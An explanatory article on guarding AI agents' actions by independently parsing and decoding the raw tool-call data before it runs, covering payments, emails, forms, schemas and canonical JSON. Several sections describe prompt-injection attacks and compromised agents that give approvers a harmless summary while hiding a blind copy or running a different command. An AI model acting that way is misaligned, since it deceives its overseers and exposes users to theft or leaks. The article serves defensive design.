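# Verifying what an AI agent's actions do by parsing the raw action data independently

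## What it means to check an agent's action from its raw data

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on its output, for example by paying an invoice, sending an email, deleting a file, signing a transaction or running a command. Many agents first describe what they are about to do, and a person or a program uses that description to decide whether to allow the action. Because the description can be wrong, checking an action from its raw data means having separate, trusted code read the exact bytes that will run instead. That code extracts the fields on which the decision depends, such as the payee, the amount, the target file or the permission granted, and passes them to the approver, which may be a person, a set of rules or another model.

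### From the request to the action

An agent's model writes text, and some of that text is a structured call that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Ordinary software extracts the call and passes it to the executor, the component that carries out the action, such as a payment. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares this chain to compiling a program: the user's wish becomes a plan, the plan becomes tool calls, and the tool calls become instructions to the operating system. A compiler is correct if the compiled program behaves as the source code prescribes, and one C compiler, CompCert, comes with a proof of this. Qu and colleagues argue that nobody has yet adequately defined the equivalent property for agents, let alone enforced it.

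An action exists in three versions. The first is the user's request, which is usually loose ("pay the landlord"). The second is the agent's summary, which is its own description of the action, given in a sentence or in fields it fills in. The third is the raw action data, which is the exact bytes or structured call that the executor will run and the only version that affects the bank account.

Any two of the user's request, the agent's summary and the actual call can disagree. If a user asks to pay a landlord 120 euros and the model writes 120 into a field that counts cents, the call will send 1.20 euros. Planted instructions can also make the call differ from the request. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an inbox, and one of the emails contains an order to forward all files to a stranger. The model receives both texts in the same context and cannot reliably tell which instructions came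 from the user. If it follows the order in the email, its summary may still be accurate ("forwarding your files to this address"), and an attentive approver would stop the action.

The approver has much less evidence of a problem when the summary matches the request but the call does not. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a report emailed to their boss. A compromised agent sends the report, adds a blind copy to an address that the attacker controls, and describes everything truthfully except the copy. All 15 language models that judged the action from this description approved it. A summary can also misdescribe a correct call. This does less harm, but the approver may refuse a payment the user wanted, or the log may record something that never happened.

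Attackers already have a technique for exploiting differences between an agent's summary of an action and the call it makes. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) discusses Lies-in-the-Loop, an attack in which a coding agent under hostile influence shows a harmless description in its approval dialog but runs a different command. The vendors who received the disclosure classed the attack as outside their threat models. Misleading text can also come from a web page. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) point out that a browser agent often takes its name for a button from the page, so whoever wrote the page chose the name. A form's destination and the values it will submit are better evidence of what a click does than the text on the button.

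An agent's action can be wrong because of error, planted instructions or deception, and each cause needs a different fix inside the agent. A check on the raw data does not have to identify the cause, because a wrong account number looks the same in the data whichever one produced it.

### A payment of 120 euros

Suppose a user types: "Pay my landlord the 120 euros for the boiler repair." The agent's summary is "Paying 120.00 euros to your landlord", and the call it has written looks like this:

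```
tool:      send_payment
amount:    12000
currency:  EUR
account:   4471-0093
label:     "Landlord"
```

A guard sits between the agent and the bank. It is a component outside the agent's reach that checks an action before it runs. The guard first passes the call to a parser, code that turns bytes into a structured value or rejects them. The parser returns the integer 12000 and some strings. The bytes don't indicate whether 12000 is in euros or cents, or who owns account 4471-0093.

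To work out what the call does, the guard needs a decoder, which is a parser plus the outside information that gives the parsed values their meaning. Here that information is the payment tool's schema, which specifies that amounts are in cents, and an address book that the user filled in earlier and the agent cannot edit. The guard uses these to write its own structured record of the action, called an effect descriptor, which lists a payment of 120.00 euros to the landlord at account 4471-0093. It identifies the payee by looking up the account number in the address book, not by reading the label in the call. The label is effectively part of the agent's own summary, because the agent filled it in and the bank in this example routes money by account number alone.

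The guard then compares the descriptor with information that does not come from the agent, such as the user's typed request, the address book and a spending limit. If the amount had been 120000, the descriptor would show 1,200.00 euros when the user had requested 120. If the account had been 4471-0098, it would not be in the address book, and the guard would report an unknown payee regardless of the agent's summary.

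It can also compare the descriptor with the agent's summary. A mismatch is a good reason to stop, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the payment is right. If a forged email in the landlord's name announced a new account number and the agent accepted it, the summary and the call would agree, and only a check against the address book would reveal that the money was going to the forger.

*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a similar protocol for real payments. It encodes the payer, payee, destination, amount, currency, fees, expiry time and several other fields in a fixed format and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any of them changes. The approval is tied to that digest. The software that connects to the payment network independently recomputes the digest and compares it with the approved one before submitting anything. Kodathala and colleagues do much the same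 for any tool call, using an effect descriptor that excludes the agent's free-text explanation.

### "What you see is what you sign"

The problem predates language models. In 1990, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues observed in *Authentication and Delegation with Smart-cards* that users of distributed systems had to trust whatever machine they used. They imagined a smart card with its own keyboard, display and clock, which they said was not on the market, so that a user could interact with the card directly.

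*Smart Cards in Hostile Environments* (Gobioff, Smith and colleagues, 1996) describes an attack on payment cards that have no display. A customer buys a 10-dollar watch battery. The shop's terminal shows the customer 10 dollars but charges the card 1,000. The customer approves, and the card pays. The customer loses 990 dollars even if the card is tamper-proof and its cryptography is sound, because the terminal is the only channel between the customer and the card. Gobioff and colleagues concluded that the problem has no solution unless the customer can learn the amount that the card received.

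A display on the card and a single bit of trusted input can be enough to fix this. The customer pulls the card out of the reader if the displayed amount is wrong, and the rest of the communication can run through the dishonest terminal. USENIX's *Smart Cards in Hostile Environments*, a summary of the conference talk, records an amendment from the audience that silence must count as refusal, because otherwise the merchant could get a wrong amount approved by distracting the customer at the right moment.

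The 1996 paper ends with the question of how users can make sure that their device signs only the document they approved. By the late 1990s, the literature on digital signatures called this requirement "what you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS. A valid signature proves that the bytes have not changed since someone's key signed them, but not what was on the screen at the time. This matters in law because a signature is meant to stop the signer from disowning it later. Josang and Alfayyadh note in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a compromised signing computer can make a person liable for something they never agreed to, and that people have strong financial motives to bring this about. European payment rules, as Kodathala and colleagues describe them, now include a version of the requirement. For remote payments, the authentication code must depend on the amount and payee that the payer sees, and changing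 either makes the code invalid. The same kind of mismatch as in the gold watch example led to the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

Taken literally, the slogan "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) is false. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that a signer never sees the bits, only one possible presentation of them. Signing software must therefore send the same bit string to the display and the signing device, but even that is not enough, because what appears depends on how the display software interprets the string. They write F<sub>S</sub> for the chain of transformations on the signer's side and F<sub>V</sub> for the chain on the verifier's side, and require that F<sub>S</sub>(doc) and F<sub>V</sub>(doc) be equivalent in meaning, at any later time and on any computer. The two presentations need not look identical.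 For example, a poor-quality fax of an order still conveys the same order if the recipient can read all of it without ambiguity.

According to Weng, agents make both parts of this harder. In the classical setting, the display software might be compromised, whereas with an agent, the component under suspicion is the one that writes the human-readable text. A signed contract is also already meaningful, but an agent's action often reaches the boundary as a low-level event, such as a request to start a program or open a network connection, which someone has to translate before a person can understand it.

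### Parsing, decoding, predicting, judging

"Checking an action" can refer to four different tasks, and people easily mistake a tool that does one task for one that does the others.

Parsing establishes whether the bytes form a valid call and which values they contain, using only the rules of the format. Decoding establishes what the values refer to. It relies on outside information, such as a schema, and can go wrong without any error message. If the guard's schema wrongly lists the amount in cents when the bank's tool takes the amount in whole euros, the guard will parse the value 12000 correctly but report it as 120.00 euros, and the bank will send 12,000 euros.

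Predicting a call's effect is a further step, because the effect depends on the state of the system when the call runs. The landlord's payment may bounce, or may duplicate one that went out yesterday. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* lists several ways the same approved call can do different things: an alias may expand to new recipients, a query may match new rows, or a default value may resolve differently. A command to delete every account that has been idle for a year can be decoded, but it deletes different accounts in March than in April.

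Deciding whether the effect is wanted takes judgment. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, stresses that a schema checks names and types, not whether anyone with authority chose the values. A forger's account number is as well-formed as the landlord's. An action can also be a bad idea even when every field has proper authority. Santos-Grueiro's example is an authorised software patch that is wrong. Approvers have limits too. Kodathala and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover a person who knowingly approves a harmful action that the screen displays truthfully, and Weng promises that the action is presented faithfully, but not that the approver understands it.

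Independent parsing, as the title uses the term, covers parsing and decoding. It only supplies evidence for prediction and judgment, but neither can begin without that evidence. For example, nobody can say whether a payment is wanted while unsure who the payee is.

### What has to lie outside the agent's reach

The guard's record is more trustworthy than the agent's summary only if the agent cannot influence how the guard produces it. Kodathala and colleagues define the agent broadly, to include the model, its context, its tools, its runtime and the machine it runs on. They assume that the attacker controls all of these, along with every chat window the agent can write to and every credential stored on that machine. The guard's code, including the parser, therefore has to be kept outside the attacker's control, as do the schemas and reference data. If the agent can edit the address book,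 for example, looking up "landlord" just returns the agent's own claim.

An agent that holds the bank credential, or has any other route to the bank, can make payments without sending the calls to the guard, so Weng assumes that every consequential action passes through the guard. The approver also needs a protected channel on which the agent can't display anything or respond. Weng assumes the attacker knows the entire design and its source code, so security can't depend on keeping them secret.

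Other designs assume that more of the system is trustworthy. Irshad and colleagues assume an attacker who controls what the agent reads, such as web pages with hidden text, but cannot alter the agent's code, the executor, the browser's own interface or the operating system. That assumption seems reasonable for an agent that only clicks and types inside a browser. It is harder to defend for an agent with a command shell, which may be able to modify a guard on the same machine. Kodathala and colleagues avoid this problem by running their guard on a separate host.

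The executor must also be trusted or separately confined, because a decoded call shows what the executor received, and the executor may do more than that. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 third-party skills, add-ons that give agents new abilities, in which 26.1 percent had at least one security vulnerability. If `send_payment` is such an add-on and secretly copies the user's bank statements to a stranger, the guard will have decoded the call correctly, but the descriptor won't show the theft.

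Researchers have implemented these conditions to varying degrees. Irshad and colleagues implemented their approval display inside a working browser. Weng's prototype, about 500 lines of Python, analyses commands and ties each approval to the exact action, but Weng only assumes that every action is intercepted and that the channel to the approver is protected.

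## Choosing the fields that must be recovered

A decoder can recover every argument of a call, but someone has to decide in advance which ones the guard's record must contain. In the landlord example, the effect descriptor held a payee, an account number and an amount. Whether those fields are enough depends on the policy, meaning the rules or the user's wishes that determine which actions may run. A firm that only wants to keep money inside the company needs fewer fields than a household that wants to pay each bill once.

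### From harms to fields

The list can be derived by writing down each harm that the policy should exclude, along with every part of the action on which that harm depends. In the landlord payment, whether the wrong person gets the money depends on the account number. Whether too much money leaves depends on the amount, the currency, the fee, and how often the payment repeats. Whether a stranger learns something private depends on the reference text printed on the payee's statement, which is easy to forget because it moves no money.

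Fields need to be classified individually because sorting whole tools into safe and dangerous ones, though quicker, fails on ordinary cases. Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, describes a service that authorises the actions of company agents and classifies each field separately. An email has a recipient, a subject, a body and sometimes attachments, but a rule against writing to outsiders needs only the recipient's domain. *MetaPermit* (2026) gives a bank example in which the user wants a refund sent. The agent legitimately needs the money-sending tool, so a check on the tool's name will also pass a transfer to a substituted recipient. The paper therefore requires the guard to deny any call whose concrete arguments the user's goal does not support.

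Some calls cause harm long after they are made. The model that approves commands in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on coding agents, is instructed to look for commands that set up behaviour to run at a later install, build, commit or startup. In banking, a standing order similarly sets up later payments.

### The completeness test

Let f(a) be the fields that the guard extracts from an action a, and let P(a) be the verdict that the policy should give when it takes the whole action into account. The field list is complete for that policy if, for every two actions a and b,

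f(a) = f(b) ⟹ P(a) = P(b).

The guard's decision depends only on f(a), so it must be the same for any two actions with the same extracted fields. If the policy should allow one and refuse the other, any rule based on those fields will get one of them wrong.

*Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026) shows that the test is also sufficient. By a standard fact about sorting a set into classes, a policy P gives equal verdicts within each class exactly when some function P̄ on the classes reproduces it, which here means P(a) = P̄(f(a)) for every action a. P̄ gives each combination of field values that can occur the verdict of any action that produces it. If the list of fields passes the test, all such actions have the same verdict, so it doesn't matter which one is used. A complete list therefore guarantees that a correct rule over the fields exists, although someone still has to write it.

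Here are two payments that a list of payee and amount cannot tell apart:

```
            payment a       payment b
payee       4471-0093       4471-0093
amount      120.00 EUR      120.00 EUR
repeat      never           monthly
```

The user asked to pay for one boiler repair, so the policy should allow a and refuse b. A guard that extracts only the payee and amount can't distinguish them, so it must either block the repair bill or let 1,440 euros go out over a year. Adding the `repeat` field fixes this. The list also needs the end date if the policy allows some repeating payments, because a payment that stops after two months and one that never stops may need different verdicts. If the policy refuses every repeating payment, the end date never changes a verdict and can be left out.

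To check whether the list of extracted fields is complete, a designer can hold those fields fixed, vary each remaining argument in turn, and ask whether any value of it should change the verdict. The designer must answer according to the intended policy, because the guard's existing rules read only the extracted fields, so any list would pass under them. Extracting every argument also always passes this test, but a shorter list is easier for an approver to read and puts less into a permanent audit log, where, as Oswal stresses, data stays for years.

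Some pairs differ only in things outside the call. In Gallo's example, the same agent presents the same key in two requests, but a write is admissible only in the one started by a request that included write permission. A duplicate of yesterday's boiler payment can also match the original in every argument. For such policies, f has to cover the call and some of its context, such as who is asking, under which request, and what has already run.

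### Fields for six kinds of action

*Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents built on different frameworks, gives a general template: the actor, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, the "blast radius" (how much the action can affect) and the context. The template works as a checklist, but building a decoder also requires knowing which argument holds each field. The table gives a starting list for each kind of action, assuming a policy against theft, leaks and unwanted destruction. A contract call is a message to a program on a blockchain.

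| Action | Fields to recover | Difference that a shorter list could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bank payment | source account, payee account, amount, currency, fees, date, repetition and end date, reference text | one payment or one every month |
| Contract call | network, signing account, contract address, function, all its arguments, currency sent with the call, fee limit, expiry | moving tokens now or letting someone else take them later |
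| Email | sending account, every recipient including copies and blind copies, subject, body, attachments | one recipient or a second, hidden one |
| File operation | operation, full source and destination paths, whether it includes subfolders, whether it overwrites, content written, new permissions | deleting one file or everything beneath a folder |
| Web form | receiving host and path, method, all field values including hidden ones, uploaded files, logged-in account | the same visible form sent to another host |
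| Database query | database, account, operation, tables, columns read or changed, row condition, row limit | changing one customer's row or all of them |

For a read, the parser also needs to recover which fields the query returns, since a query for a delivery address and a query for the customer's whole record may use the same table and row condition. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), the guard's decision specifies the query it will enforce and the fields that may be returned. The credential used to reach the database sets an outer limit on what can execute.

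The email row includes the body because a policy against leaking confidential documents depends on it. The body must therefore be in the record, even though no simple rule can judge it. Oswal's service, by contrast, never discloses the body because no rule the company had seen refers to it, which is a sound choice for those rules.

### Normalisation

Records can also fail by representing the same action in different ways. The same file, host or sum can be written in several ways, and a rule that lists only one will miss the others. Normalisation converts each value into one agreed form before any rule is applied. *Faramesh* states the ideal as Canon(I₁) = Canon(I₂) for any two proposed actions I₁ and I₂ with the same effects, where Canon turns a proposal into its record. Field order and omitted defaults should not change the record either, so a payment that leaves out `repeat` should get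 the same record as one that sets it to "never", if the tool treats them alike. This ideal is much more realistic for amounts, paths and addresses than for arbitrary programs, where it is unreachable because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs do the same thing.

**Amounts.** In the landlord's payment, 12000 meant 120.00 euros, but in yen it would mean 12,000, because the yen has no smaller unit in use. The Kuwaiti dinar divides into a thousand parts, and many blockchain tokens use 6 or 18 decimal places. A safe record holds a whole number of the smallest unit together with the currency, and the guard takes the number of decimals from a table that the agent can't edit. Stripping punctuation is not a substitute, because it turns 20.00 into 2000.

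**Paths.** A relative path such as `invoices/march.pdf` names different files depending on the executor's working folder, so the guard has to expand it to an absolute path. It may also have to follow symbolic links, file-system entries that point to another file or folder. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway resolves links only when the executor runs on the gateway's own host, since a remote guard can't check where a link on another disk leads. A guard that follows every link will misreport some deletions, because deleting a link usually removes only the link, whereas writing through it changes the file it points to.

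A web form may give its destination as `/pay`, which has no host until the guard combines it with the page's address. Kodathala and colleagues reduce web addresses to scheme, host, port and path, which drops the query string (the part after the question mark). They reject any address that contains a user name or password. Their gateway executes the stored record, so the request it sends also lacks the query string. A guard that shortened its record but let the original address through would fail the completeness test for any policy against leaks, because a query string can carry data out.

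Software that splits addresses into parts can also misread unusual input. Oswal reports that when an address has a host and port but no scheme, a standard URL parser reads the host as the scheme and returns an empty host name. The service therefore uses the parser's answer only if it contains a real host. For an email address without an @ sign, the service returns an empty domain, which matches no entry on a list of permitted domains, so the action fails. If the list contained forbidden domains instead, the empty domain would still match nothing, and the action could go through.

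**Internationalised domain names.** Domain names can contain letters from many scripts, and a standard called IDNA gives each such name an equivalent in plain ASCII characters: `bücher.example` becomes `xn--bcher-kva.example`. A Cyrillic letter and its Latin look-alike produce different ASCII names, so the guard can distinguish two domains that look the same to a person. Kodathala and colleagues apply this encoding to email addresses and also convert them to lower case. Lower-casing can merge two different addresses, because the email standard allows a server to treat "Anna" and "anna" before the @ sign as separate mailboxes, though hardly any servers do.

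### Closed schemas

A field list covers only the arguments that the designer knew about. If the bank adds `repeat` to its payment tool next year, a guard with an open schema may ignore the new argument, approve the rest and pass the whole call to the bank. With a closed schema, which lists the permitted arguments, the guard rejects any call that contains an unlisted one. Payment b can't run until someone adds `repeat` to the schema, so the completeness test only has to hold for calls without `repeat`. The drawback is that some legitimate calls fail after a tool changes.

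Kodathala and colleagues require such a schema for each tool, with a type for every argument. Their gateway denies any call that contains an unknown argument, because including the argument in the digest of the effect descriptor would tie the approval to it without telling anyone what it does. The gateway also accepts at most one amount and one currency per call and never adds amounts together, because a second, negative amount could make a large payment look small in a total. If a tool has no schema, the gateway always sends the call to the approver with a warning.

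The request formats in Oswal's service reject unknown keys, but a parameter that nobody has classified stays on the customer's side. This protects privacy, but a policy about that parameter will silently never match. In a guard that has to stop harmful actions, a silent failure to match may let the action through, so refusal is the better default. The service also relies on code in the customer's own environment, where the agent runs, to compute the fields it receives, so the design doesn't suit a guard that assumes the agent is compromised.

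Closed schemas don't help much when an argument is itself a program. For example, a tool whose only argument is a command line can have a closed schema and still run almost anything.

### Dynamic linking, and why two fields are too few

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) requires a payment's authentication code to be tied to two fields, the amount and the payee. Article 5, in the second chapter, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, calls this "dynamic linking". It also requires the provider to protect the displayed information from tampering throughout the process.

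The rule does not specify the form of the payee field. Some hardware tokens accept only digits, but an international account number (IBAN) also contains letters, so someone asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether part of the number would be enough. In *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, the EBA replied that the code can contain a meaningful part of the IBAN, or none of it, if the requirements on amount and payee are still met.

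Even for payments, the list of fields can be too short. When a payer approves several payments as a batch, Article 5 requires a code specific to the total and the payees. A batch that pays the landlord 120 euros and the plumber 40 has the same total and payees as one that swaps the two amounts, so a code that met only this wording would be valid for both batches.

The European Parliament's vote on a new Payment Services Regulation is provisionally set for 14 December 2026, and most provisions are expected to apply from late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). The present rule will therefore probably cover agents' payments for some time. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), the new regulation will extend checks of the payee's name against the account identifier to more credit transfers, which would give banks better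 evidence of who owns an account. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, interprets the regulation to mean that a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request can't skip strong authentication by counting as initiated by the merchant.

Amount and payee cover much of what matters in a bank transfer because the bank fixes most of the rest. A deletion has neither, and in an email the harm may lie entirely in the attachment. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) requires separate authorisation for the class of effect (such as deletion or cancellation), for the specific target and, once untrusted data has influenced an action that sends something out, for every destination. If a user asks about Tuesday's meeting and the agent cancels it, the user has specified the target but not asked for the cancellation. A request to cancel Tuesday's meeting doesn't permit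 the agent to cancel Wednesday's. Kodathala and colleagues found that more attacks succeeded when a simulated approver saw only payee and amount, even though the approval still covered every argument.

### The Verifiable Action Card

Irshad and colleagues built their field list for a browser, where one click can pay a bill or delete an account. Their Verifiable Action Card is an approval display that trusted code fills from the page element the agent is about to use. Before the agent clicks a button, the code finds the form around it and takes the receiving host from the form's destination, or else from the link or the page itself. It then reads every filled-in field, including hidden ones. A field whose name matches a word such as "payee" or "iban", or whose value is an email address, supplies the recipient. Names such as "amount" or "total" supply the amount, and an upload field supplies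 the file.

The finished record holds the kind of action, the receiving host, the recipient, the amount, the file and the button's accessible name. It also has a mark for actions that commit the user to something. The code sets that mark from the page's structure, such as whether the click submits a form, rather than from the button's label. The code flags a commitment as high risk if the user's instruction doesn't mention an outside recipient or the amount, or if the user only asked to read something. One test page has a button labelled "Save draft" that makes a transfer, and the card for that action shows 5,000 going to a stranger.

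The test suite contains 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Irshad and colleagues report 293 trials with five open-weight models and a smaller, separate run with GPT-4.1. Two of the open-weight models ran the full suite and account for most of the 293 trials. Attacks succeeded in 78 percent of trials with no approval step, in 72 percent when the approver saw a summary based on the button's label, and in none with the card. Agents completed 78 percent of the legitimate tasks with the card and 80 percent with no approval step. The card caused no wrongful refusals.

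The test used simulated approvers, not people. The approver for the card refuses exactly those actions that the code has flagged as high risk, while the one for the label-based summary looks for alarming words that are missing from the task. The difference between 72 percent and zero therefore reflects the flagging rule as well as the more truthful display. The result does support a claim of completeness on a small sample, because comparing the recorded fields with the user's instruction was enough to separate these attacks from these legitimate tasks. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its range for attack success without the card starts at 68 percent in some passages and at 80 percent in another, and one passage counts ten scenarios where the others count 24.

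The list would fail the completeness test on the wider range of forms found on the web. The published algorithm has one slot for the recipient and one for the amount, and each new match overwrites the last, so a form with an extra recipient can produce the same record as a form without it. Kodathala and colleagues avoid this by recording every recipient, account, address and path in the call as a target. The card also has no field for repetition, so a monthly subscription can look like a single purchase. *Approval Laundering* (2026) adds that a single confirmation card doesn't by itself distinguish cases that depend on delegation or timing, and proposes an approval credential that separately fixes the identity, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry.

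## Capturing the bytes that will run and keeping them fixed

A complete list of fields doesn't help if the call changes after the guard reads it. The landlord payment passes through several programs between the model and the bank, and any of them may rewrite it. The guard therefore has to read the call after the last program that can change it, and the executor has to run exactly what the guard read.

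### Where the guard has to stand

Agent frameworks let developers insert their own code, called middleware, between the model and its tools. Microsoft (2026) says the middleware in its Agent Framework can intercept and transform an agent's behaviour at every stage. Suppose the agent writes an amount of 120 euros, the guard approves it, and middleware then multiplies it by 100 because the bank's tool counts in cents. The conversion is correct, but the bank receives a number that the guard didn't check. If a bug makes the middleware multiply by 1,000 instead, the bank will send 1,200 euros while the guard's record still shows 120.

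The guard therefore belongs at the boundary between the agent's software and the executor. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that run computer clusters, puts a gateway between the agents and all their tool servers. For each call, the gateway sends the agent, user, tool, arguments and session details to a policy engine. The example policy allows read-only tools within the agent's own area, requires human approval for disruptive changes to live systems, and always blocks scaling a service down to zero. When someone approves a tool, the gateway also records a hash of its description and schema, which makes it possible to detect a later change in what the arguments mean.

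The drawback of this position is that the guard may not have a record of how the agent arrived at the final call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces an email whose arguments came from an earlier tool's response. The guard receives those arguments but not their origin, unless other software supplies it. A sub-agent can also bypass the guard by calling the email tool along another route, and only a check at the email service is certain to reject that call. The paper concludes that no single position both gives a view of the whole workflow and controls the boundary, and it recommends checks at several layers. For parsing, the boundary matters most because the bytes are final only there.

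### Sole possession of the key

A guard in the right place still fails if the agent can bypass it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an earlier paper by Kodathala, acknowledges that its gateway governs only the tools routed through it. The weakest of its three remedies is a program that scans the agent's configuration files and reports an error if the agent also has built-in shell, file or web tools that overlap with the gateway's. A stronger one puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, and gives it no access to the host's files.

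The strongest remedy is to keep every secret on the gateway. The agent writes a named placeholder where a password would go, and the gateway substitutes the real password only after it has authorised the call. If the agent reaches the bank by another route, its request lacks the real password and the bank refuses it. A cryptocurrency signing key belongs on the gateway too, since anyone who holds it can sign a transaction that no guard has checked.

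*Bounded Agents* (2026) adds that the gateway should fail closed, meaning that it denies an action when it can't function properly, such as when it can't write to its evidence log. In that design, the bank's own access checks also stay in place.

### Four places to run the parser

| Place | What keeps the agent out | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway on another machine | separate host and credentials | the gateway's host and its administrators |
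| Separate process on the agent's machine | the operating system's barriers between programs | that operating system and its display |
| Hardware wallet | the device's own chip, screen and buttons | the maker's software on the device |
| Secure enclave | isolation enforced by the processor or the cloud host | the hardware vendor and the enclave's code |

Kodathala and colleagues built examples of the first two. Their main design, ASU (Agent Step-Up), runs on a separate host and sends approval requests to the user's phone. For comparison, they built a version in which trusted code displays the request on the agent's own machine. That version did about as well in their experiments, but none of the experiments tested the main risk of putting the guard there, which is that the machine's display could be compromised.

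A hardware wallet, such as a Ledger or Trezor, stores a cryptocurrency signing key and signs only after the user presses a button. Software on the device parses the transaction and shows the result on the device's own screen. It resembles the smart card with a display that researchers wanted in the 1990s. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a phone's passkey, a signing key for logging in to websites, instead signs whatever value a page supplies without displaying it. Hardware wallets have little memory and small screens, so they can't decode every transaction, and pressing a button each time is impractical for an agent that makes hundreds of payments a day.

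A secure enclave is an isolated computing environment that even the administrator of the host machine is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of which program it is running. Turnkey (2025), a wallet provider, describes in *Turnkey's Architecture* how it splits the work between enclaves:

1. The Parser enclave reads the unsigned transaction, extracts its fields and signs them.
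2. The Policy Engine enclave evaluates the customer's rules using those fields. A rule might refuse a recipient on a sanctions list or allow only amounts below a threshold.
3. The Policy Engine issues a signed ruling, which contains the original request and therefore the payload to sign.
4. The Signer enclave verifies the ruling and signs the payload inside it.

Turnkey treats the ordinary program that carries messages between enclaves as untrusted. If the program altered the extracted fields or the ruling, the signature would no longer match. The fields must also be tied to the transaction they came from. Otherwise, the program could pair correct fields from one transaction with a different transaction.

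In a 2026 account of this system, written with Turnkey's chief technology officer, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, claims that even a fully compromised agent cannot move funds outside the policy's limits. This is a vendor's claim, and it depends on both the policy and the parser being correct. An attestation identifies the parser's code but doesn't show that the code reads transactions correctly. Requests approved by a customer's "root quorum" also skip the policy engine. A new account starts with a root quorum of one user, so an agent that held this user's key would not be restricted by the policies.

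The parser needs separate support for each blockchain. In early 2025, Turnkey's parser handled Solana and Ethereum-type transactions. Turnkey has since added Bitcoin, and the parser extracts each transaction's inputs, outputs, scripts and amounts. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, builds its policy engine into the signer's enclave. AWS explains that this prevents the signer from blindly signing every authenticated request.

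### How two parsers can read one call differently

Even a correctly placed guard can misjudge a call if it parses the bytes differently from the executor. This parser disagreement can happen even when neither parser has a bug. Most tool calls use JSON, a text format that represents an object as a list of names and values, and the JSON standard allows more than one interpretation of some text.

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) says that the names in an object "SHOULD be unique", which in internet standards is a strong recommendation, not a requirement. If a name repeats, the behaviour of the receiving software is unpredictable. Many parsers report only the last value, some reject the object, and some report every value and leave the choice to the calling program. If the landlord payment contained `amount` twice, a guard and an executor that use different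 parsers could read different amounts.

This is unlikely to change soon. In October 2025, a reader complained that the recommendation contradicts ECMA-404, a parallel JSON standard that doesn't require unique names. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) shows that the complaint was rejected the next day.

Large numbers cause a similar problem. The standard lets each parser limit the size and precision of numbers, and many parsers store every number as a 64-bit floating-point number, or double. According to Bray, such parsers agree exactly on integers from −(2<sup>53</sup>) + 1 to 2<sup>53</sup> − 1, or about nine quadrillion either side of zero. Just above that range, a parser that uses doubles reads 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992, while a parser with unlimited integers keeps the exact value.

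Token amounts often reach this limit, though household payments in cents never come near it. If a token has 18 decimal places, one whole token is 10<sup>18</sup> of its smallest units, so amounts above about 0.009 tokens exceed the limit.

### Rejecting, forwarding or re-encoding

The guard can refuse any call that parsers might read in more than one way. I-JSON, a stricter profile of JSON, provides rules for this. According to the RFC Archive, it requires a single character encoding, bans invalid character codes, and advises against numbers that exceed the precision of a double. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, states that I-JSON also forbids repeated names. The guard needs a parser that can detect these faults, because a library that keeps only the last value for a repeated name hides the repetition from the guard.

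Rejection is simple, but it constrains only the guard. If the guard approves a call and forwards the original bytes, the executor still parses them by its own rules. The two will interpret the call the same way only if the guard's rejection rules cover every point on which their parsers differ.

**Forwarding the parsed object.** The guard can instead parse the call once and give the executor the resulting value, so the executor never parses the agent's text. If both run in one program, the guard must pass a copy that no other code can modify. If they run on different machines, the guard must write the value out as new text for the executor to parse. This is safer than forwarding the agent's text because the guard can write the message without repeated names or other ambiguities. The guard must also protect the message from changes in transit. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro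 and Romero-Ruiz (2026) found that components in agent software often disagree about the same call, and that parsing once and executing the resulting object worked in their tests.

This doesn't determine how an argument will be interpreted if it is itself a shell command or a database query, because the shell or database will parse that text again.

**Re-encoding into canonical form.** A canonical form gives each value a single agreed encoding, so equal values have equal bytes and the same digest. *RFC 8785* defines one for JSON, called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS). It removes spaces between elements, sorts the names in every object, keeps lists in their original order, and writes each number and character in one fixed way. In this form, the landlord payment is:

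```
{"account":"4471-0093","amount":12000,"currency":"EUR","label":"Landlord","tool":"send_payment"}
```

A version with the fields in another order and the amount written as `1.2e4` produces exactly the same bytes.

JCS accepts only numbers that fit in a double, so Rundgren and colleagues require larger integers to be written as strings, and treat money the same way. JCS doesn't normalize numbers inside strings, so `"055"` and `"55"` have different digests even if an application reads both as 55. A tool's schema therefore has to specify one way to write such numbers, for example without leading zeros. JCS also doesn't merge different Unicode sequences that look identical on screen.

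Canonicalisation starts from a value that a parser has produced. If the guard's parser silently dropped one of two amounts, the canonical form would contain only the amount it kept, with no sign of the other. *RFC 8785* therefore tells applications to confirm that the input is valid I-JSON before acting on it. Even then, the digest protects the action only if the executor runs the canonical bytes or recomputes the digest from what it is about to run. A round-trip check, which re-encodes the parsed value and compares the result with the original bytes, can catch input that wasn't in canonical form.

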